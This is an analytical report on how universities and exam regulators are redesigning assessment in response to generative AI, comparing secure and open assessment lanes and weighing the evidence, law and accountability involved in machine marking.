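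Rules still have some use, because students who want to behave well need to know what their university allows. Carrigan (2026) has some sympathy with the case for structural change but expects the change to take a long time in universities that are short of money. He fears that trust in qualifications could collapse before then, so he wants universities to work on both rules and structural change.

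Teachers can change the structure of an assessment without moving it into an exam hall. The blog post *Universities' (and teachers') cheap talk on generative AI and assessment* (2025), which quotes the paper at length, includes two of its other suggestions. Teachers can add checkpoints to a long project, such as a live discussion of a student's developing argument. They can also link tasks so that each one builds on the student's earlier work. Linking tasks is weaker on its own, because a student can give a chatbot the earlier work too, so at least one of the linked tasks needs to be supervised.

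### Two lanes at Sydney and Bath

The University of Sydney has turned this distinction into a policy, the "two-lane" approach, which Carrigan traces to a 2023 article by Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman. Liu also wrote *Talk is cheap* with two co-authors. The table combines the university's *Sydney Assessment Framework* with its guidance to staff (2025).

| | Lane 1: secure | Lane 2: open |
|---|---|---|
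| Purpose | To establish what students have learned | To help students learn |
| Where staff plan it | Mainly across a whole degree | Mainly within each course |
| Conditions | In person, with supervision | Unsupervised |
| Use of AI | The examiner decides | Students may use it where relevant |
| Typical tasks | Exams, oral assessments, supervised practicals | Reports, portfolios, discussions |

*Sydney Uni students will use ChatGPT, so let's teach them how* (Bridgeman and Liu, 2025) explains that the university has in effect "banned the banning of AI" in lane 2. Staff may not restrict AI use there because they could not enforce the restriction.

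*Teaching in the Open Lane* (Mason, Piwek and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly different division at the University of Bath, where students have access to AI in the open lane but not in the closed lane. At Sydney, a task can be secure and still allow AI. For example, an examiner could watch a student question a chatbot about the causes of hyperinflation, then ask her which of its claims she would trust. That task would not fit Bath's closed lane because it uses AI, and the open lane would not require anyone to watch the student.

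The University of Bath is introducing the lanes in the 2026/27 academic year, and prepared for the change with workshops for 250 academics in 13 departments. Its reasoning, given in a presentation, is that staff can police AI use only in closed conditions, but closed tasks cannot cover everything a course is supposed to teach. Other universities seem to be moving the same way. Slides from Wonkhe (2026), a higher education news site, report a shift from traffic lights to "open vs closed" in interviews with leaders at more than 28 institutions.

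The two-lane model doesn't specify how to combine marks from the two lanes. Suppose each lane counts for half of the course mark, and a student scores 25 in the supervised exam and 75 on an open report. Her average is 50, a lower second, although she failed the only task that showed what she could do alone. A university can prevent this by requiring a pass in the secure tasks or by reporting the two marks separately.

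Requiring students to pass the secure tasks separately makes those tasks decisive. *The off-ramp* argues that the two-lane approach will reverse progress on inclusive education, because only secure tasks will count when a university has to defend its degrees. Teachers might design open tasks around disabled students' needs, but those students would still have to pass the secure ones. The objection is strongest where the only secure tasks are timed written exams.

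### What each design secures and costs

A department can choose from several kinds of task. The staff hours in the table are for a class of 200 students and are based on assumptions, not a trial.

| Design | What it secures | What it tends to miss | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised written exam | Unaided knowledge and reasoning | Long research and redrafting | 84 |
| Oral exam | Explanation and response to questions | Sustained written argument | 200 |
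| Practical circuit | Performance of a skill | Skills outside the chosen tasks | 267 |
| Supervised writing sessions | Who wrote the final text | Who did the thinking between sessions | 97 |
| Remote exam with proctoring | Some control over students at home | Help that the camera cannot see | 77, plus fees |
| Open task with AI | Quality of work with tools | What a student can do alone | 67 |

Each written answer takes 20 minutes to mark, which adds 67 hours to any format that includes one. The exam also needs five invigilators for three and a half hours each. The oral exam takes two examiners half an hour per student, including time to agree a mark. The practical circuit has ten eight-minute stations, with an examiner at each. The writing sessions are three two-hour meetings in groups of 40, with one supervisor per group. For the remote exam, staff spend half an hour on each of 20 recordings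 that the software has flagged. A department can replace any of these numbers with its own, but orals and practicals will still take a lot of staff time because the hours grow with every student.

A *supervised written exam* is the cheapest way to secure unaided work from a large class. It also treats students alike, since they all answer the same questions at the same time. University Affairs' *Reconsidering the value of exams in the age of AI* lists logistics, security and validity as limitations. Students with disabilities may need extra time, a separate room or a computer, and each arrangement takes more space and invigilators. In *ChatGPT or no ChatGPT, exams must be scrapped*, Katie Stripe, a learning designer at Imperial College London, argues that hardly any professionals have to recall information in a fixed time. In her view, a truly inclusive assessment would let students use their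 usual tools, so that nobody needed special arrangements.

Better exam questions can partly address that complaint. If the history department gives candidates six documents about the 1923 crisis and asks which are most reliable, the exam tests how well they judge sources, which the original Weimar essay barely tested. Candidates could also bring books and notes, as long as they had no network connection. But no exam question can test whether a student can spend three weeks looking for documents and change her mind.

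In an *oral exam*, the examiner can follow an answer with a question that nobody could have prepared for. If a student says that reparations caused the hyperinflation, the examiner can ask why prices stabilised while Germany still owed them. The think tank EDSK notes that oral assessments also develop the spoken communication that employers often find lacking. But fluent speech may not be part of the construct that a history exam is meant to measure, so a student who stammers or is speaking her third language could lose marks unfairly. Marking can't be anonymous either, because examiners see and hear the student. Two hundred orals also take several days, and students who go early can tell the others what to expect.

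A 15-minute conversation with one examiner about each take-home essay takes less staff time. It would add 50 hours for the whole class, or five hours if the department called a random tenth of students. A student who had a chatbot write eight essays during her degree would then have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of facing at least one conversation about them, which may deter some people. However, a poor answer is weak evidence that a student didn't write the essay, so the department should mark the conversation as a separate task and not use it to interrogate students about authorship.

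*Practical performance* is the obvious choice when the construct is a practical skill, though few history assessments could take this form. EDSK gives the example of music, where a live performance is the most appropriate test, and notes that assessing creative subjects is more subjective. Medical schools already use circuits like the one in the table, in which students examine a different patient or actor at each station. Using several stations and examiners makes the total score more reliable than one long encounter would.

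*Supervised writing sessions* keep more of what makes coursework valuable. Students choose a question, read for weeks and discuss their ideas, but they write the text in front of a teacher, who keeps the drafts between sessions. A student can still have a chatbot plan her argument at home and memorise the outline, so the sessions give better evidence that the prose is her own than that the ideas are. Asking her to respond to an unseen document in the last session would reduce that advantage. The sessions also take teaching time, and a student who is ill or caring for someone may miss one.

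*Open tasks* need the least supervision but the most thought from whoever sets them. As the dispute about the construct showed, they measure students only if a skilled user does clearly better than a chatbot alone. Villena argues that a student who can find the flaws in an AI's reasoning, build a better argument and defend it under questioning has begun to demonstrate judgement. The questioning is essential because another chatbot could find the flaws and write the better argument. Open tasks may suit many disabled students because these students can use their own software and work at their own pace, but unequal access to the best models remains a problem.

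### Phones, glasses and earpieces

The secure lane depends on invigilators keeping AI out of the room. Ofqual (2026), England's exams regulator, wrote to exam boards on 2 March that they had reported about 5,000 malpractice cases a year over the previous three years. Almost half involved a phone or another communication device in an exam. In 2025, students lost an entire GCSE or A level in 1,125 cases and had marks deducted in nearly 2,000. Having a phone is a breach even if the student never uses it, so these figures do not measure how many students cheated.

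Wearable devices are harder to spot. Glasses with a camera could send the question to a language model and show the answer on the lens, or play it through a hidden earpiece. In its second letter, *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (Ofqual, 2026), the regulator asked exam boards on 18 November to explain by 30 November how they were dealing with wearables. It expects boards to train invigilators to recognise these devices in time for the summer 2027 exams. The letter gives no number of cases.

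Training will probably help less as wearable devices look more like ordinary ones. Schools can ban watches, but they cannot ban glasses or hearing aids, and inspecting them takes time and singles out students with disabilities. Blocking the signal would not stop a device that runs a small model by itself. A supervised exam is still more secure than a take-home one, because a student in the hall has to hide what she is doing from several people. But examiners can no longer assume that a quiet room with no phones is secure, and an exam taken at home and monitored only by webcam is much less secure.

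### Exams taken at home

Remote exams spread during the Covid lockdowns, and many universities kept them. Newton and Draper sent freedom of information requests to 133 UK universities about the 2023/24 academic year. Of the 119 that gave a usable answer, 93 (78%) had held exams online with no invigilator present. Proctoring, in which software or a remote invigilator watches the student through a webcam, was rare. Of 89 universities, nine used proctoring or browser-locking software for all their remote exams, and 61 used neither for any. The 68 universities that supplied numbers had held 16,744 unproctored exams between them.

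Unproctored exams were already vulnerable to collusion and paid help, and language models have since become very good at answering the questions. Newton and Draper cite averages of 54% for the first versions of ChatGPT and 75% for GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams, and 94% for GPT-4o on the UK's medical licensing assessment. Yet in a survey, 47 of the 67 universities that answered a question about the following year had no plans to hold fewer unproctored exams. The survey is more than two years old, so some will have changed their minds.

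In August 2026, the think tank Policy Exchange published a report by Newton that called on universities to stop using unsupervised remote exams "immediately" and return to in-person assessment, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests 'immediately', urges report* (2026). The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include technology providers, agrees that unprotected exams are vulnerable. However, in *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment*, it proposes keeping remote exams but securing them with identity checks, online invigilation, locked software and human review.

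Some evidence supports the association's position. Newton and Draper cite two studies in which online invigilation reduced cheating, as well as research on students' worries about privacy, cost and whether it works. Remote exams also help people who live far from a test centre or find it hard to travel. But a webcam shows only part of a room, so it can miss a second screen or an earpiece. A student who looks away to think may also seem suspicious. Online invigilation is a reasonable precaution for a low-stakes test, but it offers too little protection when the result can admit someone to a profession.

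The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a large professional body, announced in December 2025 that it would end remote exams from March 2026 in all but exceptional circumstances.

### What regulators have asked for

In November 2026, the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, published *Making AI work for students*, a study with Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching. The study draws on conversations between June and September with more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. Students were often unclear about whether and how they could use AI, and universities usually could not establish whether someone had followed the rules. The regulator concludes that secure approaches "will often be the most effective". It also welcomes tasks that use AI in realistic ways, but warns that they need careful design to remain valid and reliable.

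The study shows what worries people in universities, but it did not compare secure and open tasks or measure what either costs. Similar caution applies to the claim in *Making AI work for students*, a blog post by leaders of the two organisations (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), that Bath has made its assessments more resilient with the two-lane model. Bath is only introducing the model this academic year, so the post can judge the design but hardly the results.

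The regulator also issued guidance because institutions wanted to know how its conditions of registration apply to AI. It does not require any particular kind of assessment. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, agrees that the regulator should hold universities responsible for their standards, but complains that it has told them what to achieve but not how. Most universities have no plan to follow and little money to spend. Replacing a take-home essay with a two-examiner oral, for example, would triple the staff hours needed to assess a class of 200, based on the figures above.

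Ofqual can go further, because it sets rules for the qualifications themselves. In its March letter, Ofqual announced no changes to any subject. It said that exam boards had detected relatively few cases of AI misuse in coursework, but that teachers were worried about its true extent. It asked boards for stricter checks by students and teachers that the work was the student's own. In its November letter, Ofqual wrote that it would "soon" propose changes to non-exam assessment in A-level history and in the three A-level English qualifications, which students usually take at 18. It did not say whether it wants to remove the coursework, supervise it or reduce its weight. Other subjects may follow.

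Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), started earlier, asking every institution for a plan for dealing with AI. All of them responded, according to the Digital Education Council. TEQSA's 2025 guide, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, describes detecting AI use with certainty as "all but impossible", as Future Campus reports in *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*. The guide sets out three routes to reform. The most thorough is to plan assessment across an entire degree, with secure assessments at several points, as Future Campus explains in *From Compass to Map*. A degree with 24 courses might then need six or eight secure assessments instead of 24, although each would have to cover more.

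TEQSA can do more than advise institutions, because it also decides on their registration and accredits their courses. In a presentation to vocational colleges, *TAFE Talks* (TEQSA, 2025), it said it planned to judge how well institutions manage the risk when making those decisions. But registration normally lasts seven years, so some institutions may not be judged until several new generations of models have appeared.

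### Is a return to exams the worst response?

Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, responded to the English guidance by calling a return to in-person exams "the worst thing we could do" (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'*). She was objecting to exams as "a whole-institution approach", but she was also disappointed that the Office for Students had listed them as a possibly secure method at all. Josh Freeman of the Office for Students replied that it was not the regulator's place to tell institutions exactly what to do. *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams* (Turner, 2026) gives a fuller account of her remarks, though its headline wrongly names Ofqual instead of the Office for Students.

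Chris Rust thinks that people who welcome a return to traditional exams have misread the guidance. In *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (Rust, 2026), he notes that the word "traditional" appears only once in the study, in a reference to the University of Melbourne's list of secure methods, which also includes practical options. He warns against overturning decades of progress in assessment merely to keep AI out. In his title, he also defends formative assessment, whose purpose is to help students learn.

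Coursework can assess skills that timed exams miss. If a history degree were marked entirely by three-hour exams, it would not measure long research or redrafting, and students would have less reason to practise them. Students who think well but slowly would seem less able than they are. Even if the exams were secure, they would give evidence of only a small part of what the degree is meant to assess, a problem called construct underrepresentation. They might also not be secure, since a few candidates could cheat using smart glasses.

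But coursework measures these abilities only when students do the work, and its value for learning depends on the same condition. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how to weigh the two problems. Suppose marks on a timed exam have a correlation of 0.6 with the ability to carry out historical research, and marks on honest coursework have a correlation of 0.8. Now let a share u of students submit a chatbot's essay. Assume that they are as able as their classmates on average, and that their marks have the same average but are unrelated to their ability. The correlation for coursework becomes

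r = (1 − u) / √(1/0.8² − u)

| Share of chatbot essays (u) | 0% | 10% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of coursework marks with ability | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Coursework remains the better measure until about a third of the class submits chatbot essays. It loses its advantage sooner if those essays earn higher marks than students' own. In the HEPI survey described earlier, 12% of students admitted to including AI text directly in their work. Even if each of them had submitted an entire chatbot essay, the correlation would still be 0.73. On these numbers, Coate is right that universities should not replace all coursework with timed exams.

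However, the correlation describes a whole class, and a degree has to be justified for each graduate. When 12 essays in 100 come from a chatbot and nobody can tell which, the department cannot vouch for any student on the basis of the essay alone. The exam covers less of the construct, but a pass shows that the student herself knew something. This assurance matters most where a graduate's failure could hurt someone, as in medicine, and least where the mark only guides further teaching. The need for it is also a good reason to reject Coate's second objection, since an exam is often the only secure evidence a university can afford for large classes.

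Supervised writing sessions avoid much of this dilemma. Suppose their marks have a correlation of 0.7 with research ability, lower than for honest coursework because students write in a fixed time, but higher than for an exam because they have read for weeks. The sessions would then measure that ability better than unsupervised coursework once more than about 18% of students submitted chatbot essays, and they would show much more about each student. For A-level history, this seems a better change than abolishing coursework, provided that schools can find the classroom hours. University departments could use supervised sessions for a few major assignments and exams for basic knowledge. They could leave the remaining coursework unsupervised but give it too little weight for a chatbot's essay to decide anyone's degree.

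## What must be shown before a machine may mark, and who answers for errors?

A department that moves its essays into supervised rooms still has to mark them. If it wants a machine to do this, it needs evidence that the marks will be right for its own candidates, and it must decide who has to correct any that are wrong.

How much evidence is needed depends on what the marks are used for and what the machine does. Williamson explains that a program that marks alone needs much stronger evidence than one that only checks human marks. Agreement with human marks shows only that the machine can predict them, so anyone who claims that it marks better than people, or for the same reasons, also has to show which features of an answer raise its mark.

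| What to show | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on this exam | Compare machine and human marks on scripts that the developers never used |
| Fairness | Compare the machine's errors across groups whose work is equally good |
| Correct grades | Count the grades that change, especially near boundaries |
| Stability | Mark a fixed set of scripts again after every update |
| Resistance to odd input | Alter scripts in known ways and mark them again |
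| Errors come to light | During live marking, have people mark a random sample without seeing the machine's marks |
| Appeals work | Keep enough trained people to re-mark disputed scripts from scratch |

### What ten stray letters can do

Debelak and Ziegler turned several of these requirements into tests and tried them on DistilBERT, the small model described at the start. They trained it on 7,783 school essays about eight topics and had it rate each essay high or low. Averaged over the topics, its ratings matched the human ones 93% of the time on the training essays and 84% of the time on 2,597 essays not used in training. A vendor who reported only the first figure would make the model look much better than it is.

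Accuracy on the unseen essays also varied widely by topic, from 92% on the best to 73% on the worst. On the worst topic, the model gave a high rating to half of the essays that human markers had rated low. The data did not include the writers' sex or background, so Debelak and Ziegler could not test for bias against groups of people. They recommend checking overlapping groups too, such as girls who are learning English and speak Spanish at home. Each such group is small, so a school district would need many more scripts to measure bias with any precision.

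To test for odd input, they inserted ten random letters into every essay and had the model rate it again. They measured the stability of the ratings with Yule's Q, a correlation for two-way tables:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Here a is the share of essays that stayed low, d the share that stayed high, and b and c the shares that moved up and down. Q was above 0.99, and Debelak and Ziegler call the model robust. But 8.9% of the unseen essays fell from high to low, or one in seven of those the model had first rated high. Only 0.1% moved up. When almost no essays move up, b is close to zero and Q is close to 1, however many move down. If the line between high and low were a pass mark, an exam board that looked only at Q would not notice that 9% of its candidates had failed because of ten typing errors.

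Altering answers in other ways can reveal other weaknesses. Williamson cites research by Lottridge and colleagues in which shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense in complex language fooled marking systems built on BERT, a small language model, more easily than an older feature-based program. A model may also ignore part of an answer. Ofqual requires marks to reflect all the admissible evidence, but a mark alone doesn't show whether the model used only the first half of the essay. A tester could replace the second half with a much weaker one and see whether the mark falls.

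Tests on even a good set of old scripts may overstate how well a machine will mark. Candidates who know that a machine will mark their work may change how they write to suit it, so an exam board should repeat its tests on scripts from candidates who have been told.

### Two marks at a grade boundary

Suppose grades in a history exam change at 50, 60 and 70, and the machine gives each of two scripts two marks too few. A script worth 65 gets 63 and keeps its grade, but a script worth 61 gets 59 and drops a grade, so the applicant could lose her university place. Both mistakes add the same amount to the average error.

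Random errors also do more harm near a grade boundary. If the machine's errors have a standard deviation of 3 marks, a script worth 61 has a 37% chance of being marked below 60. A script worth 65 has about a 10% chance of getting the wrong grade in either direction. An exam board should therefore publish how often grades change as well as the average error, as Corsi and colleagues did for degree classes.

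The obvious remedy is to have people mark every script near a boundary, but this can use up much of the saving from machine marking. If boundaries are ten marks apart and scripts are spread evenly, 40% of scripts fall on the four marks around a boundary, such as 58 to 61 for a boundary at 60. If a test has a single pass mark, set at the average, and a standard deviation of 10 marks, only about 16% of scripts fall on the four marks around it. A professional licensing test could therefore keep more of the saving than a school exam with many grades.

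### LanguageCert's first phase

The English test provider LanguageCert is validating its own marking system in three stages. Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025) report the first stage in *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*. The system combines a fine-tuned BERT model with measured features, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. LanguageCert preferred this design to a generative model because it expected its marks to be more predictable.

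In the study, 2,394 people each completed two writing tasks, marked out of 32. The researchers' targets were a correlation with human marks above 0.80, fit to a Rasch model, and fewer than 10% of scripts on which the machine and human marks differed enough to need a senior examiner. The system met all three. The correlation was 0.87 on both tasks, and the marks differed by that much on about 1.5% of scripts, compared with about 10% when two people mark.

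Comparing 1.5% with 10% overstates the machine's advantage. The 10% comes from comparing two individual markers, while the 1.5% comes from comparing the machine with final marks, which average two people's marks and include a senior examiner's corrections. Averages contain less random error, so any marker would agree with them more often. If human errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a third human marker would differ from the average of two by more than the limit on about 6% of scripts. The machine's rate is still lower than that, but the gap is much smaller than the published one.

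The machine also never gave top marks. On the first task, human marks ranged from 1 to 32 and machine marks from 4 to 28. An average correlation does not show this difference, which would matter to a candidate who needed a very high score. Coniam and colleagues do not say whether the scripts in the study included any of the 2,232 used to train the system. If they did, the agreement would be inflated.

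LanguageCert has a commercial interest in a good result, although its researchers acknowledge that this study is not a full validation. It does not report results by group or compare the machine's marks with those of several independent markers. Those analyses belong to later phases, and the multi-marker study was still a plan in December 2025. The first phase is therefore reasonable support for continuing the trials, but not for letting the machine mark alone.

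The results also apply only to the second version of the system. New tests are needed after every retraining and after any unannounced update to a commercial model. Freezing the model prevents such changes, but the machine then goes on applying an old standard while the syllabus, the teaching and the candidates change. Testers also can't assume that a sensible setting will help. Williamson cites a trial by Tate and colleagues in which turning down a model's randomness made some marks more variable.

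### Marking systems already in use

Singapore's education ministry keeps the stakes low with Markly, a tool that comments on students' essays. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) reports that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can use it, and that some schools are piloting it in English, history and social studies. Teachers review, edit or reject its suggestions and remain responsible for what students receive. One English teacher gave it three to five scripts he had marked in detail, and his class then reached a sixth draft within about two weeks. He leaves the grading feature off and grades the final work himself. If Markly makes a poor suggestion, the student can correct it in the next draft.

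Texas uses automated scoring in higher-stakes tests. Since December 2023, the state's education agency has used it for open-ended questions in its school tests, with people reviewing at least a quarter of the scores, according to The Texas Tribune. A later rescoring raised the official ratings of nine schools and five districts, but the agency said the engine had marked none of the responses whose scores changed. Those responses were very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, and the engine marks longer ones.

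In 2025, a technical fault led Massachusetts's AI scoring system to give wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com story. A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in July, while districts were checking preliminary results. One essay had received 0 out of 7 and deserved a 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays and rechecked random batches of others, and the matter was settled by early August. The state said the fault affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

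The errors affected 0.19% of the essays, too few to show up in an average. If they were scattered at random, the state would have needed to re-mark about 1,600 essays for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A check for improbable marks, such as a zero for a long essay on the right topic, would probably have found them sooner. The case also shows the value of letting teachers see the scripts and marks before results become final.

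Language test providers adopted machine marking early. According to Williamson, this is because their tests measure the same skills in similar candidates year after year, so they can spread the cost of validation over many sittings. England's school exams, by contrast, use new questions each time, and some researchers want the machine's accuracy checked on every new question. People would have to mark a sample of answers to each one first.

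Universities may start using machine marking with much less preparation. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) notes that the makers of learning platforms already advertise built-in grading tools. These tools appeal because marking is a lot of work. He calculates that a lecturer who marks 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each reads and writes 85,000 words in total. The London School of Economics adopted principles before a pilot year in 2025/26. Gordon and Walker (2025) drafted these principles, which keep human judgement in the marking and exclude dissertations on taught programmes.

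### Why Ofqual requires a person

In England, AI may not be the sole marker of work for a regulated qualification, including work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023) explains that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". The ban does not cover every kind of computer marking. Ofqual's 2024 policy on AI puts programs that apply fixed rules written by experts in a separate category.

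The reasons behind a regulator's definition matter more than the definition itself, because the regulator could rewrite it. Ofqual's conditions require assessors to understand the marking criteria and apply them accurately and consistently. Williamson argues that current models do not exercise academic judgement, which she describes as thinking about another person's thinking. She adds that students expect an expert to read their work, and that teachers who mark exams take what they learn back to their classrooms.

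Williamson answers the objection that human markers are black boxes too by citing the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that such comparisons look only at individuals. Institutions know that individuals make mistakes, and they build procedures to catch them. Exam boards, for example, train markers, align their standards and monitor their marks. This is a good argument against exempting machines from scrutiny, but a weaker one for banning them permanently, because a board could put a machine through similar procedures. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for machine marks in important exams, given the right evidence and safeguards.

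Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as promising for checking marks and training markers but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Sir Ian Bauckham, who heads the regulator, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. He also warned that AI marking would complicate appeals, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*. If a person reviewing an appeal finds that the machine gave a wrong mark and nobody can explain why, the board cannot tell which other scripts have the same fault and may have to re-mark them all.

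People remain responsible for errors. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from an English awarding body, holds assessors "fully accountable" for their marks even when AI has helped. This makes it clear whom students should complain to, but it can be unfair to assessors whose employer gives them a tool without evidence of its accuracy, or too little time to check it.

### European law and automated decisions

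Under the EU's AI Act, systems that evaluate learning outcomes are high-risk. The duties for these systems include managing risks, keeping records, testing accuracy and arranging human oversight, and they fall on both the developer and the organisation that uses the system, such as a school or exam board. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the date these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

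As Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out, the list covers only specified uses of AI in education. A program that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from her usual pattern may fall outside the high-risk category, according to an example in the Act's preamble. European law and Ofqual therefore both treat checking a person's marks more leniently than awarding them.

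Data-protection law already applies to machine marking. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. This probably covers refusing a university place but not marking a practice quiz. The regulation allows such decisions in some cases, for instance with the person's explicit consent, but she can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits automated decisions more widely but keeps these safeguards.

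A person's signature may not be enough to exempt a decision from these rules. Under the UK Act, the test is whether a person was meaningfully involved. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score could count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A university that approved nearly every machine mark without reading the work might face the same argument, although it is uncertain how far the ruling applies to essay marking.

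### What happens to academic judgement?

Universities in England and Wales have a further reason to care who marked an essay. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the student complaints adjudicator cannot consider any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. A student can complain that the university lost a page of her essay, but not that her mark of 58 should have been 62.

In October 2026, Jim Dickinson argued in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* that AI could weaken this protection. The adjudicator defines academic judgement as one for which an academic expert's opinion is essential, so the protection assumes that an expert looked at the work and formed an opinion. Students cannot dispute that opinion, but whether anyone formed one is a question of fact, which they can dispute.

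Dickinson mentions a 2025 case in which an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator reasonably gave more weight to the marker's account than to a detection tool. If AI had officially produced the first mark, the marker would have had to explain what she had done herself, which would have been harder.

The argument is plausible but untested, because the university in that case denied using AI. A student who won on this point would probably have the work marked properly by an academic, which might not raise the mark. The protection should still apply if the academic reads the whole essay and reaches her own view, even if she consults software afterwards, but it is weakest where the university can show only that she clicked "approve".

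### Is a person who approves the mark an independent check?

Ofqual's rule, data-protection law and the academic judgement defence all rely on a person doing more than accepting the machine's mark. An experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece suggests teachers may not correct that mark enough. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, showed teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark and randomly told them the mark came from either a colleague or AI.

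The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10. According to Silicon Canals, some teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. Wonkhe reports that when the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair mark if they believed the suggestion came from AI. When it was too generous, this belief made no difference, so the extra deference to AI only hurt students.

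The 22% is relative, so if teachers fell one mark short after a colleague's suggestion, they would fall 1.22 marks short after the AI's. The experiment had no comparison without a suggestion, so it does not measure how far a suggested mark moves teachers from their own judgement. Teachers could also work out the right answer by counting, which they can't do with essays. Deference could therefore be greater when they mark essays, but the experiment did not test this.

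A small pull towards the machine's mark can disable the other safeguards. Suppose an essay deserves 62, the machine gives it 52, and the university sends an essay to a second examiner whenever the machine and the lecturer differ by more than 5 marks. A lecturer who marked the essay alone would give it 62, and the 10-mark gap would trigger a review. If she sees the 52 first and moves six-tenths of the way towards it, she gives 56. The gap is now 4 marks, so nobody reviews the essay, and the university records close agreement between the machine and the lecturer. Those records would be useless as evidence that the machine is accurate, and a developer who used them to retrain it would reinforce some of its mistakes.

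Marking in parallel avoids this problem, because the lecturer gives her mark before she sees the machine's. But it saves no marking time, and Williamson sees "no efficiency gain" in having people review every machine mark either. As Dickinson argues, a first pass by AI saves time only if the academic does not redo the thinking, and then the judgement is no longer hers. A university should not use a quick approval of the machine's mark as evidence of independent judgement.

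If a university lets staff approve machine marks, it can measure how well they check them. It could take essays that several people have already marked, attach machine marks that are wrong by a known amount, and mix them into the normal workload. Lecturers' approval is meaningful if they correct nine out of ten large errors, but if they correct only three, the university should go back to marking without the machine's suggestion. The test should include marks that are too low as well as too high, since the Greek teachers were slower to correct low marks when they came from AI.
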